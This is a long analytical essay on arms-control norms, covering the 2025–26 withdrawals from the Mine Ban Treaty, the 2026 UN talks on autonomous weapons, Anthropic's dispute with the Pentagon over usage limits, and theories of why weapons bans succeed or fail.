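In March 2025 ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended that their countries leave the Mine Ban Treaty. In April Finland's prime minister announced that Finland intended to leave too. All five countries sent formal notice between June and August. The three Baltic states left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

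The governments cited the threat from Russia. The Baltic states are small, so their armies have little room to retreat while they wait for allied reinforcements. Finland has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia and cannot put soldiers along all of it. Mines could slow attackers during the first days of a war and free troops to fight elsewhere. Russia also remained outside the treaty and was using mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, so by staying in, the five countries would have kept a rule that their likely enemy ignored.

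The treaty's rules gave them a reason to leave early. A withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but a member at war when the six months end must stay in until the war is over. A government that waited for an invasion before giving notice would therefore be too late. The United States had objected to this rule in 1997.

A country may leave the mine ban treaty because it thinks invasion has become more likely, even if mines are no more effective and the stigma against them is no weaker. Suppose that mines would be worth 40 to a country if it were invaded, and that avoiding the stigma of leaving is worth 2. If the country puts the chance of invasion at 1 per cent, the expected value of mines is 0.4, and it stays. If the chance rises to 10 per cent, the expected value is 4, and it leaves. The threshold is 5 per cent.

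The Red Cross study disputed the value of 40. If a government believed that mines would be worth only 10 in an invasion, their expected value would be 1 even at the higher risk, and it would stay in the treaty. The fighting in Ukraine made that belief harder to hold. In 2023 dense Russian minefields did much to stop a Ukrainian offensive, even though Ukraine had modern Western vehicles and clearing equipment. The minefields contained anti-tank and anti-personnel mines, and Russian artillery and helicopters covered them. It is hard to say how much the anti-personnel mines added, but the five governments could no longer assume that a modern army would cross a minefield in two hours.

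The five countries' membership history fits the same explanation, since they accepted the ban while the risk of invasion seemed low. The Baltic states joined the treaty between 2003 and 2005, around the time they entered NATO. Finland stayed out for years because its army wanted to keep mines, and joined only in 2012, the same year as Poland. Finland, Lithuania and Poland now plan to make anti-personnel mines, and Poland has said it may need a million of them on its borders with Russia and Belarus.

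The stigma may also have weakened while the threat grew. The United States had sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine only months before the five governments announced their plans, so they could expect little criticism from their most important ally. The threat was clearly the main cause of the withdrawals, but they are not a pure test of an unchanged norm against a larger threat.

### The campaigners' reply

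Campaigners say the five governments underestimated the harm to their own people, since they would lay most of the mines on their own soil. Mark Hiznay, an editor of the *Landmine Monitor*, warned in a statement quoted by Common Dreams, an American news site, that the consequences of using mines can last for decades. Farmers and returning refugees would face them long after the soldiers had gone. Campaigners also argue that the ban still works. Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* (2025) calls the treaty the most effective tool against the suffering that mines cause and notes that it is still gaining members.

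When the members met in Geneva in December 2025, some delegates acknowledged the five countries' security concerns, while others denied that any military benefit could justify the harm. The meeting's final report expressed "regret", which New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said was too weak. No member appears to have proposed sanctions, and the five countries' standing in NATO did not suffer. A statement of regret carries very little stigma for a state that believes it may have to fight for its survival.

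The governments still acted as if the norm mattered. They gave notice, followed the legal procedure, explained themselves in public and promised to respect the other laws of war. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had joined the biological weapons ban and cheated in secret. The *Landmine Monitor* for 2026 lists none of the five among the states that laid new mines.

### Ukraine and the casualties of 2025

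Ukraine could not withdraw in the same way because it was already at war. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty. The other members rejected this because the treaty does not allow suspension, and they asked Ukraine to keep working within it. Landmine Monitor had reported growing signs in 2024–25 that Ukraine was using anti-personnel mines, and the following year it confirmed new use. Ukraine had therefore broken the ban while fighting for its survival, though it had remained a member, at least formally, for more than three years of full-scale war before announcing the suspension.

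The survey that confirmed Ukraine's use also counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, the highest total since 2020. At least 1,955 of them died, according to *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) in the Norwegian technology magazine Teknisk Ukeblad. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that civilians made up 84 per cent of the casualties and that half of them were children.

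The five withdrawals cannot explain this increase. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which had joined the treaty, accounted for just over half of the casualties. Myanmar's army and its opponents both lay mines in a civil war, and many Syrians returned to mined land after the Assad government fell. The total is still far below the rough mid-1990s estimate of 2,000 a month, though the newer figure includes only recorded cases. The ban probably contributed to the decline, because members destroyed their stocks and cleared land, but the end of several large wars in the 1990s also reduced the number of new minefields.

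### Do the members that stayed face a similar threat?

The five states that withdrew made up only 3 per cent of the treaty's 166 members. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have recently joined, and MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) puts membership at 162. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the norm cascade that began in 1997 has not reversed.

But most of these members have little reason to want mines. The Marshall Islands and Tonga have no land borders to defend. Most members in Latin America and Western Europe do not expect a ground invasion, and any invasion of Japan or the Philippines would come by sea. Their membership shows that the norm is widely accepted, but not that it can outweigh a strong military reason to use mines.

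Some members do face fighting. Thailand and Cambodia fought along their border in 2025. Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines there, which Cambodia denied, and neither country left the treaty. Armed groups use mines against several West African governments that remain members, but those governments' armies depend on open roads and would gain little from mining their own countryside. Lebanon joined after a destructive war with Israel, but its army had taken little part in that war, and the country wanted help clearing its many old minefields.

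Norway, the closest comparison, is the only one of the six European NATO members bordering Russia that stayed in the treaty. It had hosted the final negotiations in 1997, so leaving would have hurt its reputation more than it hurt the others'. Its border with Russia is also only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the thinly populated far north, so mines there would protect less. The norm may well have outweighed some military value in Norway's decision, but the other five, which have longer or more exposed borders, all left.

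## Autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. A landmine also explodes without a human decision at that moment, but it stays where soldiers put it. An autonomous weapon can search a wide area with cameras, radar or other sensors and attack whatever matches its description of a target. The person who launches it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when.

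### Older air defences and newer drones

Some weapons have been able to operate autonomously for decades. Since 1980 the US Navy has fitted ships with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, because a crew may have only seconds to react. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) also counts the Harpy, an Israeli drone, as fully autonomous. The Harpy circles until it detects a radar and then dives onto it.

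Even defensive systems can make fatal mistakes, though few people object to a gun that shoots down missiles over the sea. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, largely automatic American Patriot air-defence batteries mistook a British and an American aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

Many newer drones are only partly autonomous. The operator uses a screen to choose which vehicle to attack, and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, so jamming the radio link no longer saves the target. With different software, the same drone could look for vehicles on its own.

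Governments have tried to define autonomous weapons by function. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, described them as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. The group's final report of September 2026 excluded weapons for which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. The definition therefore covers a drone sent to destroy any tank within ten kilometres, but not one that follows a chosen vehicle. It is less clear whether the definition covers a drone whose operator points it at a column of trucks and lets the software choose one.

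### The campaign and the UN talks

A group of academics worried about military robots founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, but governments paid little attention until Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012. That October, Human Rights Watch and other groups formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which launched publicly in London in April 2013. Several of the campaign's organisers had worked on the landmine and cluster munitions bans. By May 2020 the campaign had 160 member organisations in 66 countries.

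The campaign quickly got the subject onto the UN's agenda. CCW members held expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group met for years without starting to negotiate a treaty. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* describes one session at which both countries objected to references to human control.

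In 2023 CCW members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). The instrument could be a treaty or voluntary guidelines. Governments then spent three years on the elements. Belgium complained of a "consensus spree" in which delegates deleted one paragraph after another, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF.

Campaigners also went to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote but cannot bind anyone.

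| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

The early resolutions mainly asked for reports and consultations. The latest urged CCW members to start negotiating and kept nearly the same support. According to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a report in the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus joined the United States in voting against it, and China abstained. The voting shows that most governments accept a standard against unrestricted autonomy, or at least do not want to oppose one in public, but that several states with large weapons programmes will oppose it openly.

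### What governments agreed in November 2026

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. When the CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a binding protocol within a year. The United States proposed voluntary guidelines, arguing that governments could adopt them at once, without ratification, and revise them as technology changed. It also said that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

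| | What the expert group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | Binding protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Compromise proposal | Binding protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Final decision | An instrument, legal status undecided | 2028 | 10 a year |

On 21 November, members agreed that the expert group would "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. The group will also recommend whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. It will meet for two weeks in 2027, split between March and August–September, and report in 2028.

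The conference therefore neither banned anything nor agreed to negotiate a ban. It did go further than the 2023 decision, because the group will now draft the instrument itself and not just a list of elements. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The verb "elaborate" was not new. Members had told the group in 2021 to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022), and five years later they had no treaty.

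Members also endorsed the elements that the expert group had agreed in September. Under these elements, responsibility cannot pass to a machine, and states should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an attack, and make it possible to switch the weapons off where feasible. The ICRC objected that the group had mostly restated general principles of the laws of war. The elements left out two proposed bans that the ICRC considered essential, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those whose behaviour nobody can adequately predict.

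### How the consensus rule shaped the result

Supporters of a treaty might have won a vote under the rules used for the landmine treaty, which required a two-thirds majority. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate, 66 of them CCW members. Midway through the conference, it published a new count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Two thirds of the CCW's 128 members is 86, so the supporters might have had enough votes if most of the 98 were members.

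Russia did the most to block the talks. On the first day, it refused to approve the agenda during a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Members never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and continued in informal meetings.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) of Lex International, a group that supports a treaty, describes how the text weakened during the last night. Delegates first replaced a "protocol" with an instrument containing "binding and non-binding elements". By about two in the morning, the draft proposed to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions but left open whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions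 had disappeared.

Under a consensus rule, a state that is content to leave without an agreement has great power over states that want one. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing (Stanciuc, 2026, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*). Russia did not fear that outcome. The expert group must also agree its 2028 recommendation by consensus, so Russia and the United States can each block a protocol again.

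Russia's obstruction made other governments' reluctance less conspicuous. EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France proposed a mixture of binding and voluntary provisions, and Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting on a protocol. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian, diplomats accused Russia of stalling in bad faith but said American delegates were looking for wording everyone could accept. The summary also lists China, Iran and Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one.

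The consensus rule explains why a large majority settled for such weak wording, but not why the leading military powers opposed a treaty. A majority vote could have started negotiations, but a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, and the United States and Russia could have stayed out.

### Rosert and Sauer's comparison

In 2020, Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, and argued that it was partly to blame for its own slow progress. They agreed that governments would hardly have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN without it. But they thought it had copied the strategy of earlier campaigns, although autonomy was a different kind of problem.

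| Factor | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Blinding is cruel | Mines maim civilians | "Killer robots" |
| Typical injury | Permanent blindness | Lost limbs | None |
| What to ban | A fairly recognisable weapon | A fairly recognisable weapon | A function that many weapons could have |
| Legal basis | No unnecessary suffering | Protection of civilians | Human control, not yet a binding principle |
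| Main organisations | ICRC and Human Rights Watch | Both, with more than 1,000 other groups | Human Rights Watch and about 160 groups, with the ICRC sympathetic |
| Leading governments | Sweden and France | Canada | None |
| Forum | CCW | CCW, then separate talks | CCW |

The campaign did well at recruiting organisations, informing diplomats and winning publicity, but its problems began with its message. The phrase "killer robots" attracted journalists, who often illustrated their articles with pictures of the Terminator, but it made the weapons sound like science fiction. Opponents could then say the talks were premature, as governments had said about blinding lasers in 1986.

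The campaign also had no equivalent of Tun Channareth, the landmine survivor who spoke at events for the earlier campaign against mines. An autonomous drone kills with the same explosives as a drone flown by a person, so doctors cannot tell from the wounds which kind was used, and campaigners had no distinctive injury to show, as they had with mines.

Rosert and Sauer's main objection is that autonomous weapons are hard to define. A stigma works best when people can easily tell the forbidden weapon from permitted ones, but engineers can add autonomy to many kinds of weapon, and a commander can turn it up for one task and down for the next. An outside observer might see no difference between an autonomous weapon and a remotely operated version of it.

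The early legal argument had a similar weakness. Campaigners said that machines could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers. This had been a powerful charge against mines, which will never be able to make that distinction, but software may get better at it. The United States exploited this weakness in 2026 by arguing that autonomy could make attacks safer for civilians.

Rosert and Sauer proposed three changes. The campaign should argue mainly that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity, an objection that would hold however accurate the machine became. It should ask for a duty to keep weapons under meaningful human control instead of a ban on a category of weapons. It should also stay in the CCW but press members to decide by majority vote, which the Convention allows.

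Rosert and Sauer's framework covers arguments, allies and institutions, but it leaves out how much armies want the weapon. The campaign against mines could cite the Blagden study to argue that armies would lose little by giving mines up. Nobody has made a comparable case about autonomy, and Rosert and Sauer themselves list its attractions: it needs fewer people, works without a radio link and reacts faster than any human operator. Better arguments might have won more supporters by 2020, but probably not Russia or the United States.

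### The campaign's reply

The campaign was already changing its approach when Rosert and Sauer wrote. In 2019 it published a treaty outline that included a positive duty to maintain human control, which they welcomed. It now also campaigns against "digital dehumanisation", the treatment of people as data for machines to sort. This objection is close to the argument about dignity.

Some of the other criticisms have become harder to make. In 2020 only 30 states supported a ban, but by November 2026 the campaign counted 98 in favour of a binding instrument. Critics had also called autonomous weapons science fiction, but Brazil's delegate told the 2026 conference that they were "not weapons of the future" and that armies were already using them.

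Campaigners now put most of the blame on the CCW. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who helped negotiate the cluster munitions and nuclear ban treaties, said that governments could write a treaty in 15 months and dismissed the five years the United States had requested. Paul Hannon, a Canadian disarmament campaigner, commented under Løvold's article that the CCW had achieved nothing of substance since 1995 and was no longer the route to a treaty.

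The growth in support suggests that the campaign's strategy was better than Rosert and Sauer thought. But the new support came mostly from states that do not lead in military AI, and the United States went from voting for the General Assembly resolutions to voting against them.

Rosert and Sauer's preferred remedy, replacing consensus with voting, also looks less practical than it did in 2020, because members could not adopt even ordinary rules of procedure in November 2026.

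### Autonomy in Ukraine

While diplomats argued about wording, jamming gave both armies in Ukraine a strong reason to automate their drones. A remotely operated drone is useless without its radio link, which electronic warfare units can often cut near the target. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the think tank CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need an average of fewer than one and a half drones per hit, down from nearly seven.

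Most of this gain comes from software that follows a target the operator has already chosen, so a treaty based on the expert group's definition would allow it. Armies also have a substitute for this software, since both sides fly drones connected to their operators by long fibre-optic cables. Jamming cannot affect the cables, but they limit the drone's range and can snag or break.

It is harder to say how many drones choose their own targets. Campaigners say that armies have tested or used such weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists believe armies have used them in a few instances but not yet deployed them widely. But drones that can recognise and follow a tank already have part of what they need to search for one.

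Software that recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon if an officer approves each attack, but the approval may be little more than a formality when decisions are made quickly. The American military reportedly aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If 100 officers shared that work equally, each would have six minutes for a decision that might kill dozens of people.

### American policy and the new command

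The US Department of Defense issued its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published its first report on the subject. Officials had been preparing it for months, so they were not responding to the campaign. The directive's 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and it is not a ban, though it is often mistaken for one.

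The US directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some systems are exempt, including human-supervised defences for ships and bases, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent. The directive mainly protects the United States from errors by its own weapons, such as those of the Patriot batteries in 2003, which is a strategic benefit that would exist even if autonomous weapons carried no stigma.

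In October 2026 the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, as Stanciuc reports, about two years before the UN expert group is due to finish its work. The command will probably give more officers a professional interest in autonomous weapons. In 1995, by contrast, William Perry could easily cancel a blinding laser because few senior officers cared about it. The command's creation does not prove that the United States will rely on full autonomy, since many of its weapons may have human operators.

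### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Armies buy much of their AI from private companies, so campaigners may also be able to restrain armies through their suppliers. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that its suppliers accept any lawful use.

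Anthropic refused, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement on 26 February that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He did not condemn the weapons in principle, and accepted that they might one day be important for national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to use AI for either purpose, but that the law and the government, not a contractor, should set the limits on military operations. Their argument has some force in a democracy, because voters can remove a president but not a company's managers.

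The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. It said the agreement preserved similar limits, though critics argued that these mostly repeated existing law and policy.

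Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked them, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. The lawsuits concern whether the government may punish a supplier for its terms. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not stop the Pentagon from building autonomous weapons with another supplier's software.

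A refusal restrains a state only if no other supplier will step in. If each of four companies had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all four would refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. In practice, the companies watch each other. One company's refusal might encourage the others to refuse, but severe punishment of that company gives them a reason to comply, and they may want to bid for the contract it lost.

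The dispute also concerned a kind of AI that many autonomous weapons do not need. A drone can recognise a vehicle with a small image-recognition program running on a cheap chip, and Phalanx has operated without modern AI since 1980. The refusal attracted publicity and may have led OpenAI to ask for limits of its own, but there is no sign that it prevented the United States from acquiring any weapon.

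### A treaty outside the CCW

Løvold and other campaigners want supportive governments to negotiate elsewhere, in separate talks, as Canada did for landmines, or through the General Assembly, which organised the talks on the nuclear ban. Rosert and Sauer advised against this in 2020 because the campaign had too few supporters and no government willing to lead. More than a third of states now support the campaign, which passes Finnemore and Sikkink's rough threshold, and Austria or Brazil could lead.

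A treaty on autonomous weapons would still lack the critical states. Japan's government argued in 2024 that rules would work only if the states with advanced technology took part. 日本時事新聞 points out that a treaty without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. Restraint makes sense for a country in that position only if its rivals accept it too.

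A separate treaty could still stigmatise the weapons, influence some states that don't join and bind members that have the industry to build them. But most of its first members would have no autonomous weapons to give up, whereas many of the landmine ban's first members owned mines and destroyed their stocks. Supporters would also lose the main advantage of the CCW, which is that Russia, China and the United States all take part.

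### A ban on weapons that target people

The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest. In her Lieber Institute article, Natalie Nunn similarly recommends banning systems that select and attack human targets without meaningful human control. Armies could still keep autonomous defences against missiles and drones, and perhaps weapons that target radars or tanks. A ban on machines that hunt people would also be nearly as clear as a ban on gas, and so simple enough to serve as a focal point.

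Armies would give up less under this ban than under a general one, but the military value of what they would give up has been growing. In Ukraine, a drone that searched for infantry by itself would be useful against the same small groups of Russian soldiers that the American mines were meant to stop.

Breaches would also be hard to prove. A drone's wreckage might contain its software, but the explosion could destroy it, and the owner could say that an operator had chosen the target. As with secret biological weapons, stigma deters less when exposure is unlikely. If investigators can prove one breach in ten, a state that would lose 6 from stigma if caught expects to lose only 0.6. Reciprocity would also be less effective, since neither side can respond to a breach it cannot recognise, and either may retaliate for one that never happened.

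### Rules on human control

Governments find it easiest to agree that people should remain in control. The expert group's elements already include much of this idea, and the United States said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons in the week of the conference. The agreement is broad partly because the wording is vague. "Meaningful human control" could require a person to approve every target, but an officer could satisfy the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" by setting the area and duration of an attack and then letting the weapon operate on its own.

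More specific duties would make the idea easier to enforce. Nunn suggests that states should be required to record what autonomous weapons did and where, build in safeguards against failure, share information after a conflict and help people the weapons wrongly harmed. Tamper-resistant records could show whether an operator had chosen a target, which would make a ban on targeting people easier to verify. However, armies would hesitate to show an enemy records that reveal how their weapons work.

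The ban on unpredictable weapons that the ICRC failed to get in September is probably the one military powers could accept most easily. No commander wants a weapon that may attack its own side, and the Pentagon already tests for this under its directive. Such a ban could spread good practice to less careful armies, but it would restrain the leading powers very little because they already have their own reasons to follow it.

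## What separates the bans that held from those that did not

Armies have mostly kept gas and expanding bullets off the battlefield, but they have bombed cities since 1914 and are now buying autonomous weapons. The table compares the seven cases, with the two bans of 1899 on separate rows. The ratings are judgements. Some changed over time, since armies expected much more from gas in 1915, for example, than in 1939.

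| Weapon | Perceived utility | Substitutes | Clarity of the line | Ability to detect a breach | Fear of a reply in kind | Campaign | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Moderate, but high against unprotected people | Explosives | High from 1925 | High for use, low for hidden stocks | High between equals | Strong in the 1920s | Mostly held |
| Expanding bullets | Modest | Ordinary bullets | High | Fairly high | Moderate | Outcry, little organisation | Mostly held |
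| Bombing from the air | High | Few | Low for rules about targets | High for damage, low for intent | High at first | Moderate | Failed |
| Biological weapons | Low in the US, high in the Soviet Union | Nuclear and conventional weapons | High for use, low for research | Low | Low | Moderate, led by scientists | Mostly held, with one vast breach |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | None as a deterrent | High | High for use | Very high | Very strong | Unused since 1945, but not given up |
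| Blinding lasers | Low to moderate | Guns, dazzlers | Fairly high | Low | Moderate | Strong | Held, but barely tested |
| Landmines and cluster munitions | Moderate, rising since 2022 | Partial | High | Fairly high | Low | Very strong | Held mainly where the threat was low |
| Autonomous weapons | High and rising | Partial | Low | Low | Moderate | Strong | No ban |

A weapon's military usefulness and the availability of substitutes come closest to distinguishing the bans that held from those that failed. States refused to give up bombers, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons, all of which they valued highly and could not fully replace. A clear rule helps but is not enough, since "no nuclear weapons" is as clear as "no gas" and nine states still have nuclear weapons. The ease of detecting violations is a poor guide to whether a ban will hold, since anyone could see a bombed city, while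 the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons factories for years.

The strength of a moral campaign predicts little about whether a ban will hold. The 1899 ban on expanding bullets has mostly held, though nobody organised a mass movement for it. Millions of people marched against nuclear weapons without persuading any of the main nuclear powers to disarm.

### Treaties, possession and use

A ban can succeed as a treaty and still leave the weapon in use, or fail as a treaty while states hold back anyway.

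| Weapon | Treaty | Possession | Use in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Nearly all states have joined | Members have destroyed their declared stocks | Uncommon, mostly against weaker opponents |
| Expanding bullets | Widely accepted | Legal, and common among police and hunters | Rare |
| Bombing from the air | The 1899 ban lapsed, and rules on targets followed in 1977 | Most armed forces | Routine |
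| Biological weapons | Some 189 members | Few suspected programmes | Very little known since 1945 |
| Nuclear weapons | No nuclear-armed state has joined the ban | Nine states | None since 1945 |
| Blinding lasers | Widely accepted | Legal | No proven case since the ban |
| Landmines | 162 members, without the largest military powers | Members destroyed over 53 million | Growing again |
| Cluster munitions | 124 states have signed or joined | Members have destroyed their stocks | Russia, Ukraine, Iran and others |
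| Autonomous weapons | None | Spreading | Limited, and hard to confirm |

The number of members is a poor guide to how much a treaty restrains them. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law counted 120 members of the CCW protocol banning weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, 116 of the protocol on incendiary weapons and 110 of the protocol banning blinding lasers, as of July 2024. Armies had little use for undetectable fragments, so they accepted a complete ban. They value incendiary weapons, so the protocol on those weapons mainly limits using them near civilians.

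Scharre and Lamberth find that a rule's legal status has little or no effect on whether states keep it. By their account, the United States and the Soviet Union had no formal agreement against pursuing anti-satellite weapons or neutron bombs, yet both refrained.

Law matters more for possession than for use, because a state that has scrapped a weapon cannot use it on impulse. If only use is banned, a government at war still has the weapon in its depots and can decide to use it. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, members of the cluster munitions convention finished destroying their stockpiles in 2023. Finland and Poland, which have left the mine ban, now have to produce mines before they can lay many.

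### Three accounts of why bans succeed

Watts looks for qualities in the weapon itself that make states tolerate or resist regulation. He considers effectiveness the most important, and divides it into access and dominance. A weapon gives access if it can reach enemies that other weapons cannot, as flame can reach soldiers in a bunker, and dominance if it can win a war. States also resist rules on weapons that their forces have already bought and learned to use. They more readily give up weapons that cause wounds that are hard to treat with ordinary medicine, such as those that leave undetectable fragments.

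Watts adds three qualities. Public notoriety, which campaigners can create, makes a weapon easier to regulate. Novelty has had mixed effects. Disruptive weapons, those that can upset the existing military or social order, give the leading powers a reason to want a ban, but such bans nearly always fail. In 1139 a church council condemned the crossbow, which threatened the mounted nobility, but armies kept using it.

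Crootof (2015) asks what makes governments both adopt a ban and keep it. She lists eight factors:

- unnecessary suffering
- indiscriminate effects
- low effectiveness
- other means of achieving the same military result
- a clear and narrow rule
- earlier regulation
- public concern
- commitment from enough states, including those that have the weapon

Most failed bans, she finds, concerned weapons that were both extremely effective and unique in what they could do.

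Some of these factors explain less than others. Campaigners accuse almost every weapon of causing unnecessary suffering, so the accusation doesn't distinguish successful bans from failed ones, and Crootof herself gives it little weight. Commitment by the important states comes close to restating the result, because it leaves open why those states are committed.

Scharre and Lamberth separate the desirability of arms control from its feasibility. States find a ban desirable if the weapon seems horrible compared with its military value. A ban is feasible if the rule is clear, armies can follow it, each side can see whether the other is complying, and only a few states need to agree. The distinction explains how governments that sincerely wanted to spare cities could still bomb them.

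Fear of retaliation can make even a minor weapon unattractive. In the First World War, German soldiers carried a bayonet with a saw edge for cutting wood. Scharre and Lamberth recount that Germany withdrew it after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing men they caught with one. The bayonet's reputation endangered the soldiers who carried it, and Germany could easily cut wood with something else.

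All three accounts treat military utility as the most important factor, but they disagree about how useful gas was. Watts thinks chemical weapons never offered enough advantage to count as effective. Crootof says they have proved useful in many situations, and treats the ban as an exception to the rule that states keep effective weapons. Scharre and Lamberth point out that even the threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which restrict breathing, vision and aim. If specialists cannot agree on how useful the most thoroughly studied banned weapon is, analysts can easily adjust their estimates of utility to fit whether a ban held.

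Each account also has cases it explains poorly. Scharre and Lamberth count the biological weapons ban as a success, but it fits their idea of feasibility badly because the rule depends on a laboratory's purpose, which outsiders can hardly check. Landmines fit Watts's scheme badly, since armies everywhere had them and surgeons knew how to treat the wounds. He accepts this and concludes that patient campaigning can overcome such resistance to a ban. All three accounts are better at explaining why states keep nuclear weapons than why they have not used them since 1945.

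### Military culture in the Second World War

Legro (1997), in *Which Norms Matter?*, tested whether restraint in the Second World War was better predicted by norms or by military culture, meaning each service's settled beliefs about how to fight. He compared the rules on gas, submarines and the bombing of cities, and judged the strength of each norm by how specific it was, how long it had lasted and how widely governments accepted it. He found that culture predicted restraint better.

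The rule on submarine warfare contrasts most sharply with the ban on gas. A 1936 protocol accepted by both Germany and Britain generally forbade submarines to sink merchant ships before putting the people aboard in a place of safety. The rule was about as specific as the ban on gas, but Germany abandoned it within months of the start of the war. German submariners had prepared to attack shipping, while the British navy saw submarines mainly as support for its battle fleet and kept to the rule longer.

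The same explanation fits the Royal Air Force's readiness to bomb and most armies' neglect of gas. Historians can find such beliefs in pre-war manuals, exercises and plans, so they do not have to infer them from what the services later did.

Other differences between the three weapons weaken the comparison. A submarine has no room for a merchant crew and is easy to sink on the surface, so its captain could obey the rule only at great risk. An army could obey the gas rule by leaving its gas shells in storage. Britain depended on imports by sea far more than Germany did, so the German navy had more to gain from breaking the submarine rule than the British navy did. The American navy fits Legro's theory less well. Its submarines had trained mainly to attack warships, but the navy ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor.

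Legro's result therefore counts against the idea that a specific, widely accepted rule will hold by itself. Norms may still matter, because a norm may have shaped the military culture years earlier, as Price and Tannenwald argue happened with gas.

### How selection and hindsight distort the record

Campaigns can appear to work even when they have no effect, because campaigners have limited money and prefer causes they can win. Suppose there are 20 nearly useless weapons and 20 useful ones, and states would give up 80 per cent of the useless weapons and 10 per cent of the useful ones whether or not anyone campaigned. If campaigners choose ten useless weapons and two useful ones, states would give up about 68 per cent of the weapons they campaigned against, but only 35 per cent of the rest.

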